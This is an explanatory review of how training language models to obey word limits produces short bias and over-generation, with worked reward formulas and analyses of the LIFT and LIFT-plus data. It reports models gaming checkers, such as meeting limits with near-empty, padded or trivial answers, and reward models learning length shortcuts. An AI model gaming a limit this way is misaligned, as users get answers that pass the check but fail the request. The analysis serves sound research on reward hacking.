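# Short bias and over-generation in models trained to obey a word limit

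## Word limits, requests and what counts as gaming a limit

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a prompt. Many prompts set a length as well as a task, such as a summary in 100 words or less, an essay of 2,000 words or more, or a headline of exactly eight words. Developers train models to respect these limits because people often need text that fits a space, and because a short program can count words with very little computation. Models trained this way can fail the user in two ways while still meeting the limit. Short bias means answering so far below an upper limit, in extreme cases with only a word or two, that the answer leaves out what the user wanted. Over-generation means running far past a lower limit, or past any useful length, with repeated or empty text.

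In the prompt "Explain how vaccines protect a community. Answer using 180 words or less," the first sentence is the request, or what the user wants done, and the second is the length instruction. Compliance is whether an answer meets the stated constraint, whatever its content. Answer quality is how well it serves the request, judged apart from compliance. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) divide prompts the same way in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They score the two separately, using programs to test the constraint and language models to rate from 1 to 10 how well the answer serves the request.

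Length instructions come as upper limits ("or less"), lower limits ("or more") and exact targets, and they differ greatly in difficulty. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models all three kinds, at lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, and scored the lengths of the answers out of 100. Nineteen models averaged above 90 on upper limits, but only six did on lower limits. On exact targets, 23 scored below 60, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 75.4. This order is as one would expect, since a limit of "180 words or less" allows every length from 1 to 180, while an exact target allows only one. But the scores measure only length, and an answer with no content can still meet an upper limit.

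### Preference pairs, reward models and checkers

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers. Later stages of training use judgements of the model's own answers. Short bias and over-generation arise in these later stages.

The oldest form of judgement in wide use is the preference pair: one prompt with two answers, one of which a rater has marked as preferred. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it puts the probability of the rater's choice at

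$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters; adding the same constant to both changes nothing, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ small. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

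That loss does not include the rater's reasons for choosing an answer. If preferred answers tend to share some surface trait, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring answers on that trait.

In the next stage the answering model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where it began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the answering model on the pairs themselves. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, give its loss, which for one pair equals

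$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(x,y_w)-\beta\,h(x,y_l)\big),\qquad h(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The difference $h(x,y)$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer and, multiplied by $\beta$, it replaces the reward. The rest is the same Bradley-Terry loss as before. DPO therefore makes the rejected answer, including any good content in it, less likely relative to the preferred one, whatever the reason for the rejection.

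Reinforcement learning can also do without preferences. A checker is a program that tests whether an answer meets a constraint, and its result can serve directly as the reward. In the form that Yoon and colleagues use, an answer $y$ to a prompt with $n$ constraints earns the share of them that it meets,

$$R(y)=\frac{m(y)}{n},$$

where $m(y)$ is the number of constraints on which the answer passes its check. For a single word limit the reward is simply 1 or 0. The request $x$ appears nowhere in the formula.

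A common way to train on such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the checker scores each, and each answer then receives an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. An answer with an advantage of zero has no effect, so the model learns nothing about the limit from a prompt on which every answer passes.

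### Ordinary length bias

Length is the most notorious surface trait that reward models pick up. Raters and reward models tend to prefer longer answers, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much of early preference training this length bias could explain. The researchers trained small models with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, against learned reward models. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preferences, average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, up to a target. The resulting model beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the standard recipe. The judges were language models that may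 also favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, so the near-tie is weaker evidence of what human readers would have preferred.

Cai and colleagues found the same tendency in newer reward models with a cruder test. They replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt" and checked which of the two original answers the reward model scored higher. Its choice still matched the human raters' choice 58 to 65% of the time, about as often as with the real prompts. The raters preferred the longer answer in 59.8% of the pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have done nearly as well.

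Short bias is surprising because preference training pushes models toward longer answers, which should make them miss a 180-word limit by running over it. A model with short bias writes too little instead. The bias probably comes from the training that teaches the limit rather than from ordinary preference training.

### Miscounting, unavoidable loss and gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its best-known example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, because the learning algorithm did what it was rewarded for.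 Under their definition, a machine can game a specification without intending to.

Much of the literature on language models uses the term reward hacking instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat the two as closely related and attribute both to compression, in which an evaluator reduces everything people care about in an answer to one score, so very different answers come out equal. A word counter is an extreme case. Yoon and colleagues give an example with a different kind of count. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request that stood alone, the judges gave it 9.33 out of 10. When an added instruction required exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received full marks from the checker but 2.00 from the judges.

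A poor answer under a length instruction need not be gaming, because the model may have miscounted. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the plainest wording, eleven models hit the target 49.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 hit it 82.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, 62.7%. The average miss was 0.71 words, and in a repeat of the test 31.5% of answers were too short and 19.3% too long, which is consistent with models trying to hit the number and miscounting. When any length from 8 to 12 words was allowed, compliance across six of the models was 89.4%.

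Models have the same weakness with longer texts. Zhang and colleagues had models append a word count to their texts, and the counts were often wrong. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the number in the instruction whether or not it had written that many words. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) points to a theoretical reason, which is that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot count arbitrarily high internally, and proposes a prompt that makes the model write a countdown into its output. This inability to count lowers compliance, so it differs from gaming a limit, where the answer does comply.

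A limit can also be so tight that any answer must lose content. One of the outputs that Zhan and colleagues print, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 under an eight-word target, reads "Vaccines train immunity, stopping transmission between people." It is a word short, which is a counting slip, and it is thin, but no human editor could put much more into eight words. The loss belongs to the limit. This matters for measurement, because a drop in quality when a constraint appears does not by itself show gaming. The fair comparison is with the best answer that would have fitted, and a comparison with the unconstrained answer, such as the one between 9.33 and 2.00, can overstate the fault if the constraint is severe. (Five numbers are not a severe constraint on an explanation.)

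Gaming a limit means meeting it while leaving out content that the answer had room for and the model could have supplied. Whether a short answer counts as gaming depends on the request. "Paris" is a perfect reply to a question about the capital of France, with or without a 180-word limit. Gaming is also a matter of degree. A model that counts badly should leave a margin, so a 120-word answer may be prudent under a 180-word limit, but a five-word answer on how vaccines protect a community is hard to justify as leaving a margin.

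### One limit, three answers

Suppose a model in training writes three answers to the vaccine prompt, which has an upper limit of 180 words: the single word "Immunity", a good explanation in 150 words, and a fuller one in 250. A checker scores each answer, and a reader rates its quality from 1 to 10, ignoring the limit. The reader's ratings are invented for illustration, but the advantages follow from the GRPO formula, with the standard deviation taken over the three answers.

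| Answer | Checker's reward | Advantage from checker | Reader's mark | Advantage from reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immunity" (1 word) | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | −1.40 |
| Good explanation (150 words) | 1 | +0.71 | 8 | +0.56 |
| Fuller explanation (250 words) | 0 | −1.41 | 9 | +0.84 |

The user wants the 150-word answer, but neither score singles it out. The reader gives the highest mark to the answer that breaks the limit, and the checker's rewards give the empty answer the same advantage as the 150-word one. Even when two answers have the same advantage, standard GRPO averages over each answer's tokens, so, as Lambert shows, each token of a short answer receives a stronger update than each token of a long one.

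Even if one-word answers and longer answers earn the same reward, the model need not end up giving one-word answers, because the drift penalty keeps it close to its original behavior. But poor counting can make one-word answers score higher. If answers that aim for 150 words exceed 180 one time in ten, they earn 0.9 on average, while one-word answers always earn 1. The worse a model counts, the more reward it can gain by gaming the limit with very short answers.

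Preference pairs can create the same incentive. If a pair contains "Immunity" and the 250-word explanation, and the limit decides which is preferred, the one-word answer becomes the preferred one. Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, also lets an "or less" limit overturn the original preference, though its pairs start from ordinary answers rather than one-word ones.

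If the instruction is instead "180 words or more", the good 150-word explanation earns 0 and the 250-word one earns 1. A 2,000-word answer that makes its four points in the first 200 words and then repeats them to the end also earns 1. The checker's advantages are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71, so the padded answer now shares the top score. The safe way to meet a lower limit is to write well over it. Unlike an answer under an upper limit, which can't shrink below one word, the answer can keep growing until it reaches whatever cap the developers have put on output.

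An exact target prevents a model from passing with a response that is far too short or far too long. If the target is 180 words, a checker that accepts only that count rejects both a one-word response and a 2,000-word one. However, a model can still pass by writing a 90-word explanation and then restating it in another 90 words.

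## How length instructions are turned into preference data

Most preference data come from raters who were not considering a length limit. LIFT adapts such data to train models to follow upper limits. It needs no new answers or raters, because a word counter can supply every new label. The method first appeared in the preprint *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), and Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) published a shorter version of the paper under the same title.

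### From one preference pair to two

Yuan and colleagues began with OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote the answers and ranked them. They took 3,200 English requests, with the top-ranked answer to each as the preferred one and the next-ranked as the rejected one. They then built the new data in four steps:

1. Drop every pair whose answers differ in length by less than 10 words.
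2. Put the sentence "Answer the following instruction using N words or less" in front of the request.
3. Make a loose-limit pair by setting N to the longer answer's length plus 10. Both answers comply, so the rater's order stands.
4. Make a tight-limit pair by drawing N at random from between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer complies, so it becomes the preferred one, whatever the rater thought.

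Suppose a rater preferred a 250-word explanation of vaccines to a 150-word one, and on another request preferred a 120-word answer to a 200-word one. The steps give four new pairs (the tight limits are example draws):

| Rater's choice | Limit | Which answers comply | Preferred answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words over 150 | 260 (loose) | Both | 250 words |
| 250 words over 150 | 180 (tight) | 150 words only | 150 words (reversed) |
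| 120 words over 200 | 210 (loose) | Both | 120 words |
| 120 words over 200 | 160 (tight) | 120 words only | 120 words |

The preference label is reversed whenever the rater preferred the longer answer and the limit falls between the two lengths. The new label is reasonable, since someone who asks for 180 words or less has reason to prefer a 150-word explanation to a 250-word one. But nothing in the pair shows that the longer explanation lost because of its length.

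Cai and colleagues object that the reversal "fundamentally undermines the semantic quality of the data", which is too strong for a pair like the one above. The rejected answers in LIFT's data came second in a human ranking, so a reversed pair may well rank a decent answer above a slightly better one. The damage depends on what the model learns from thousands of such pairs.

Changing the instruction instead of the order can avoid reversed pairs. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), when the preferred answer breaks a constraint such as "fewer than 200 words", a language model rewrites the constraint as its opposite. The 250-word explanation then complies and stays preferred, but the pair now trains the model to meet a minimum length instead of a maximum. If every pair were made this way, the better answer would always be the compliant one, and the training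 data would never show which answer to prefer when quality and compliance conflict.

### How many pairs are reversed

Of the 3,200 original pairs, 223 were excluded because their answers were nearly equal in length. In the remaining 2,977, the rater had preferred the longer answer 1,894 times and the shorter answer 1,083 times. Each of these pairs produced two new ones, giving 5,954, the total that Yuan and colleagues report.

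The reported count of reversed pairs does not match these figures. The preprint gives it as 1,083, and an appendix to the 2025 version repeats that number. Under the method described, only pairs in which the winner is longer can reverse, which gives a count of 1,894. Either the sentence reporting the count has the wrong number, or the description of the data swaps the two groups.

The first explanation is more likely. In LIFT's data, 1,894 out of 3,200 is 59.2%, close to the 59.8% of pairs in which Cai and colleagues found the longer answer preferred. Their pairs also came from OpenAssistant and were chosen in the same way. Reversed pairs therefore probably make up 32% of the length-instructed data, rather than the 18% that 1,083 would imply.

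### A shortcut that skips the limit and the request

When only one of two answers meets an upper word limit, it is always the shorter one. A model can therefore rank every such pair correctly by preferring the shorter answer, without using the limit or the rest of the request.

In terms of the Bradley-Terry model, the shortcut is a reward that depends on nothing but length:

$$r(x,y)=-c\cdot \text{len}(y),\qquad c>0.$$

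For a tight-limit pair whose answers differ by $d$ words, the loss is then $\log(1+e^{-cd})$, which approaches zero as $c$ grows. With $c=0.1$, the loss is 0.00005 for a difference of 100 words and 0.31 for a difference of 10 words, the smallest that LIFT keeps.

The loose-limit pairs work against the shortcut, because both answers comply and the longer one often wins. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the shorter answer wins across their new data, but the count follows from their figures. It wins all 2,977 tight-limit pairs and 1,083 of the loose-limit ones, which makes 4,060 of 5,954, or 68%. The same arithmetic gives the success of two more demanding rules:

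| Rule for choosing the preferred answer | Uses N | Uses the request | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shorter answer | No | No | 4,060 (68%) |
| Take the longest answer that fits | Yes | No | 4,871 (82%) |
| Take the better answer among those that fit | Yes | Yes | 5,954 (100%) |

The preference data reward a model for taking the word limit into account, and reward it further for taking the request into account, but only through the pairs with loose limits. Without those pairs, the crudest rule would pick the preferred response every time.

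Yuan and colleagues also kept the original 3,200 pairs, which have no length instructions, in the training data. Excluding the near-equal pairs, the longer answer wins 64% of the time in this set. A model could get exactly two thirds of the 8,931 pairs in the mixture right by checking only whether the prompt opens with the LIFT sentence, preferring the shorter answer if it does and the longer one if it does not. A model that followed this rule would have short bias under an upper limit and ordinary length bias everywhere else.

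A model that learns to choose the shorter of two given answers will not necessarily write one-word answers. Most of the limits in LIFT's training data lie between 50 and 300 words, so a model that learned "shorter is better" from answers of 150 and 250 words would have to apply that rule far outside this range. Little in the data would prevent this, though. LIFT reuses existing answers and adds no deliberately empty ones, so no pair is designed to show that an answer can be too short. Only the loose-limit pairs encourage longer answers. In each of these, the longer answer is exactly 10 words under the limit, and it wins 64% of the time, which favours answers close to the limit.

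### Adding "or more"

LIFT-plus, by Cai and colleagues, extends the method to lower limits. It keeps LIFT's "or less" pairs and adds pairs whose prompts begin "Answer the following instruction using N words or more". Under a tight lower limit, only the longer answer complies, so the pair is reversed if the rater preferred the shorter one. In the example above, with a limit of "160 words or more", the 200-word answer would beat the 120-word answer that the rater preferred.

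When the data contains both "less" and "more" limits, always preferring the shorter answer no longer works. But a learner can prefer the shorter answer after "less" and the longer one after "more", and this rule is right on every tight-limit pair without using N or the request. Building tight-limit and loose-limit pairs with both words from LIFT's 2,977 originals would give 11,908 new pairs, and the rule would get 75% of them right. That share would not depend on how often raters preferred the longer answer, because each loose-limit pair appears once with each word, and the rule is right on exactly one of the two.

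Cai and colleagues treat the tight-limit pairs as the ones that teach a model to obey the limit. They argue that a loose limit may teach a model to ignore the length instruction, since both answers meet it and the preference depends only on the request. To study the tight-limit pairs, they made one set with the rater's order reversed, one with it unchanged, and a copy of the unchanged set with the request replaced by the words "empty prompt". Reward models trained on any of the three sets learned to judge length far better than quality.

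Cai and colleagues do not specify which pairs they used for their main LIFT-plus results. For three of the four reward models that allow a comparison, the reported LIFT-plus length accuracy matches, to the second decimal, the accuracy for the reversed tight-limit pairs alone. If the results do come from those pairs, the length-instructed training data had no loose limits, and the preferred answer in every such pair was the one the rater liked less. A model could then fit these pairs by preferring worse answers whenever it saw a length instruction, although the reward models also trained on ordinary pairs. Cai and colleagues also do not specify the pairs used to train their DPO models, which collapsed into very short answers under upper limits. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about LIFT's original mixture, in which half of the new pairs had loose limits.

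Yuan and colleagues separately tested lower limits, worded "at least N words". Llama3-8B-Instruct's violation rate fell to 3.2%, compared with 19.8% after ordinary DPO. They report no answer lengths or quality comparisons for these limits, so padding could have gone unnoticed.

### AlpacaEval-LI

To test upper limits, Yuan and colleagues built AlpacaEval-LI (for "length-instructed") from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests on which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They removed three requests that already had a length limit. For each of the other 802, they collected answers, written without any limit, from three of the strongest models of early 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest answer became the new baseline, and its length became the limit.

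The evaluation produces two scores. The violation rate is the share of answers that exceed the length limit. The win rate is the share that beat the opponent's answer, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's prompt includes the request but not the length instruction, and an answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. A model that exceeds the limit in 65.8% of its answers can therefore win at most 34.2% of its comparisons.

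An empty answer never counts as a violation, but it should lose to the opponent's answer, so the win rate can reveal short bias that the violation rate misses. The comparison slightly disadvantages short answers, because the opponent's answer is exactly as long as the limit allows. No compliant answer can be longer, so any bias the judge has toward length counts against the model being tested. That may be one reason win rates were low for all the models. GPT-4o won 35.7% of its comparisons and broke 39.0% of the limits.

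Cai and colleagues later made a second version by changing "or less" to "or more" and keeping the numbers. They assume that each number is close to the median length of a good answer. But each number is the length of the shortest of three answers from strong models, so it is more likely to be below the median, which makes it a tight upper limit and an easy lower limit.

### LIFT's published results

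Yuan and colleagues trained four of Meta's open models. Two were "base" models that had only learned to predict text, and Meta had already trained the other two to follow instructions. The table compares LIFT with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval-LI. The fifth column, which is not in their paper, divides the win rate by the share of answers that complied with the length limit, which removes the automatic losses.

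| Model | Training | Violations | Win rate | Wins among compliant answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 216 |
| | LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 151 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 135 |
| | LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 140 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 202 |
| | LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 153 |
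| Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% | 143 |
| | LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% | 161 |

These models are old now, but the results matter because answers did not collapse in length. Violations fell in all four models, while answers still averaged at least 140 words. In the two models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, LIFT also made answers longer. Cai and colleagues give the average limit on this benchmark as 180 words, so Llama3-8B-Instruct's 161-word average used most of the allowed length.

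Llama2-70B-Base's win rate tripled after LIFT, from 4.6% to 13.6%, but nearly all of the gain came from avoiding automatic losses for breaking the limit. Among compliant answers, its win rate rose only from 13.5% to 14.6%. Across the four models, quality among compliant answers rose slightly for two and fell slightly for two. This suggests that LIFT taught the models to comply but left the quality of their answers about the same. The comparison is rough, because the requests on which a model kept to the limit before LIFT may have been easier than the rest.

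Comparing the preferred answer with a rejected one seems essential to the method. When Yuan and colleagues trained the two 70B models only to imitate the preferred answers, with the length instructions included, the models still broke 46.7% and 50.5% of the limits.

There is also good evidence that the trained models used the number in each limit. Yuan and colleagues multiplied every limit by factors from 0.9 down to 0.1, and at 0.1 nearly all of the limits were under 50 words. Llama2-70B-Base still broke fewer than 10% of them after LIFT, but almost all of them after ordinary DPO. The LIFT model averaged 151 words under the original limits, so its answers must have become much shorter as the limits did. A model that had learned only to be brief whenever it saw "or less" would have been just as brief under the original limits.

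Sample outputs also track the limit, though the shortest hints at the failure at the low end. A user asks for help writing more neatly. Under limits of 80, 40 and 20 words, Llama3-8B-Instruct after LIFT wrote 70, 31 and 12 words. The two longer answers contain usable advice. The shortest reads "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" and gives no help, although 20 words leave room for something like "Slow down, relax your grip and copy a few lines every day." One example cannot show how common such answers were. Yuan and colleagues measured the quality of this model's answers as they scaled the limits, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The win rate varied between 23% and 29%, so quality by this measure did not collapse, although the correction may make the score lenient toward very short answers.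 Quality is less clear on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they set limits as low as a tenth of the reference solution's length. The LIFT model exceeded none of these limits, but they do not report how many of its answers were correct.

Yuan and colleagues may also have protected LIFT from collapse by how they chose which version of each model to keep. They saved a copy of the model every 200 training steps and had GPT-4 Turbo judge its answers to 253 test requests, with and without length limits. They stopped training when the average win rate fell. A model drifting toward empty answers would have started losing these comparisons, so training would have ended before the drift went far.

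## What reward models learn from length-instructed pairs

LIFT's violation rates and win rates measure finished answers, which are weak evidence of what a model learned from its training pairs. A reward model is easier to examine because it can score any answer under any prompt, so researchers can change the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. Cai and colleagues ran several such tests on base and "Instruct" versions of three small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They held back a tenth of the OpenAssistant pairs for testing and trained the reward models on most of the rest.

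### Choosing between two answers without the request

Cai and colleagues first tested ordinary reward models, trained on pairs without length instructions. These models agreed with the raters about as often when an "empty prompt" replaced the request as they did with the real one. The researchers then gave each pair the request from a different pair, so that both answers were off the subject, and agreement stayed between 56% and 64%. With either replacement, a reward model picked the same answer as it did with the real request in 85 to 92% of pairs.

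Length accounts for much of this. The table shows the share of pairs on which three of the reward models agreed with the rater, grouped by how long the preferred answer was relative to the rejected one.

| The rater's preferred answer was | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter by 100 words or more | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Shorter by 50 to 100 words | 6% | 15% | 9% |
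| Shorter by up to 50 words | 39% | 30% | 40% |
| Longer by up to 50 words | 84% | 82% | 68% |
| Longer by 50 to 100 words | 90% | 92% | 80% |
| Longer by 100 words or more | 96% | 88% | 88% |

A model that always chose the longer answer would score 0% in the top three rows and 100% in the bottom three. The top two rows are probably based on only about 33 pairs each, but all three models show the same pattern.

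Agreement when the request is removed would not by itself prove length bias, because an answer contains evidence of its own quality. Many mistakes in a worked mathematics solution, for example, are visible in the solution itself. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from mathematics problems and had a reward model pick the best of 16 worked solutions. The picks were correct 66.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% when the question was included. Without any selection, 64.4% of solutions were correct.

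Reward models may still use the request despite this result. Xu and colleagues found that pairing a solution with the wrong question, or changing the numbers in the question, disturbed its score more than deleting the question did. An unrelated request may lower the scores of both answers in a pair by similar amounts, leaving the choice between them unchanged. Newer reward models do depend on the request when they score answers to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, and the correlation between prompts' average scores and their average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

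Cai and colleagues therefore found only that the request has little influence on which of two answers wins. But that choice matters in preference training, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores.

### A test of quality and a test of length

Accuracy on the original test pairs doesn't show whether a reward model measures quality or length, so Cai and colleagues built two new tests from the same pairs.

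For the quality test, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer at two different lengths, keeping the meaning. It then expanded the rejected answer into a version longer than one of these rewrites and compressed it into a version shorter than the other. A program checked the lengths, and GPT-4o checked that each new version was about as good as its original. Each original pair gave one pair in which the better answer is shorter and one in which it is longer, so any rule based on length alone scores exactly 50%.

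The length test reuses the two rewrites of the preferred answer, which mean the same thing and differ in length. A length instruction with a number between the two lengths goes in front of the request, so only one of the rewrites complies. With invented lengths, the vaccine request might give these items:

| Test | Length instruction | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | None | Good explanation, 200 words | Weaker explanation, 240 words |
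| Quality | None | Good explanation, 260 words | Weaker explanation, 120 words |
| Length | 230 words or less | Good explanation, 200 words | Same explanation, 260 words |

Twenty volunteers, told to ignore length and format, each judged ten of the quality pairs and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. About one label in ten is therefore doubtful, so even an excellent judge might score only about 90% on this test. One likely reason for the doubtful labels is that the prompt for expanding an answer asked GPT-4o to add relevant details, which can turn a weak answer into a decent one.

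The ordinary reward models scored 54 to 61% on quality, a little better than guessing, and 49 to 53% on length. They strongly preferred long answers, but the test appears to mix "or less" and "or more" instructions, so a model that always picks the longer answer gets the "or more" items right and the "or less" items wrong. An instruction about length hardly changed these models' choices.

A high score on the length test is also ambiguous, because a reward model can get every item right without using the number, by preferring the shorter response after "less" and the longer one after "more".

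### Three versions of the tight-limit pairs

Cai and colleagues next ran these tests on reward models, each trained with one of the three sets of tight-limit LIFT-plus pairs: reversed, unreversed, and unreversed with "empty prompt" in place of each request. In the last set, the length instruction was the only meaningful text in the prompt. They also trained every model on the ordinary pairs. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on the quality test, then on the length test.

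| Reward model | Ordinary pairs only | With reversed pairs | With unreversed pairs | With unreversed pairs, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1 / 52.4 | 58.8 / 85.6 | 59.4 / 87.8 | 58.3 / 89.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8 / 51.8 | 60.1 / 86.5 | 63.2 / 85.2 | 61.0 / 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0 / 51.9 | 51.3 / 91.3 | 57.7 / 88.1 | 50.3 / 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6 / 49.0 | 60.1 / 95.2 | 56.7 / 92.3 | 58.0 / 90.7 |

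Length accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95% in every case, while quality accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly 310 to 380 items, so each score has a sampling margin of error of about five points either way. The only quality changes larger than that were for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which lost 7.7 points with reversed pairs and 8.8 points with the request removed.

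Models trained on the request-free set scored 86 to 91% on the length test, close to the scores of models trained on the other two sets, even though the test prompts contain requests. A reward model can evidently learn nearly everything the length test measures without seeing a length instruction next to a request during training. Models trained on full prompts may still have used the request, but they did not need it to obey the length instruction.

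Reversal cannot be the whole cause of the damage, because the same set contains no reversed pairs and still produced the largest single loss and the lowest average quality, 56.9%. The average was 57.6% with reversed pairs, 58.6% with ordinary pairs only and 59.2% with unreversed pairs. Reversal may still do some harm, since the reversed set averaged 1.6 points below the unreversed one, but a difference that small could be chance. When the request was present and the rater's order was kept, quality stayed within three points of the ordinary models.

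Repeating the experiment on other data gave somewhat stronger evidence that LIFT-plus pairs harm quality accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained three Instruct models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the same two tests. Adding LIFT-plus pairs brought length accuracy to between 86% and 93%, but quality accuracy fell in all three models, by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points.

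Reward models trained with LIFT-plus learned a rule for prompts with a length instruction, but they still favored longer answers when the prompt had none. When Cai and colleagues rewrote each preferred answer at three lengths with the same meaning and gave no length instruction, the models scored the longer versions higher.

### How the two scores move during training

Cai and colleagues plotted length accuracy and quality accuracy during training for two of the models trained on reversed pairs, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Length accuracy rose steeply at the start. Quality accuracy rose much more slowly, began to fall once length accuracy had peaked, and then levelled off.

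The Bradley-Terry loss offers a likely explanation for the slow rise. If $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's lead in score, the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and the strength with which that pair pushes the two scores apart is

$$\left|\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big(-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big)\right| = 1-\sigma(\Delta).$$

A pair's weight in training is 0.5 when the two answers' scores are equal and 0.007 when the preferred answer leads by 5. Once a model has learned to separate the answers in a tight-limit pair by that margin from length alone, the pair has about 1/75 of its original influence, and the model mostly fails to learn what the pair could have shown about the request. The model still learns about quality from ordinary pairs, but length also predicts the preferred answer in most of those.

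The later fall is harder to explain. A model that keeps fitting reversed pairs may learn to prefer worse answers, but Cai and colleagues do not show curves for the unreversed pairs, which would have tested this. The fall was also limited. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished at 60.1% on quality, still above the 55.6% it reached with ordinary pairs only. If the pattern is general, it supports stopping training early, as Yuan and colleagues did with LIFT when the win rate dropped.

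Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Cai and colleagues tested separately, was the one exception. At first, as with the other models, its length accuracy rose and its quality accuracy was below that of the ordinary reward model. After about 60 training steps, its length accuracy dropped sharply and its quality accuracy started to climb. It ended at 67.6% on length and 68.9% on quality, compared with 53.5% and 58.0% after ordinary training. The base version of the same model followed the usual pattern, ending at 87.8% on length and 60.3% on quality.

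Cai and colleagues call this result unreasonable, suspect that it has to do with the type of model, and leave the question to later work. The result comes from a single run, so another random seed might not reproduce it. Still, this model learned more about quality with length-instructed pairs than without them, and that exception is evidence against any claim that such pairs must reduce what a model learns about quality.

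### Moving the limit past both answers

Another experiment tests whether a reward model uses the number in the instruction. Cai and colleagues took test pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one and put an "or less" instruction in front of the request. They then raised the limit in eight steps, from 20 words below the shorter answer to 20 words above the longer one, and recorded the gap between the two scores at each step. For a preferred answer of 120 words and a rejected one of 200, the steps are as follows:

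| Limit in words | Which answers comply | Gap expected from a good reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 110 | Neither | The difference in quality |
| 120, 147, 173 | The preferred one only | Larger |
| 200, 210, 220 | Both | The difference in quality again |

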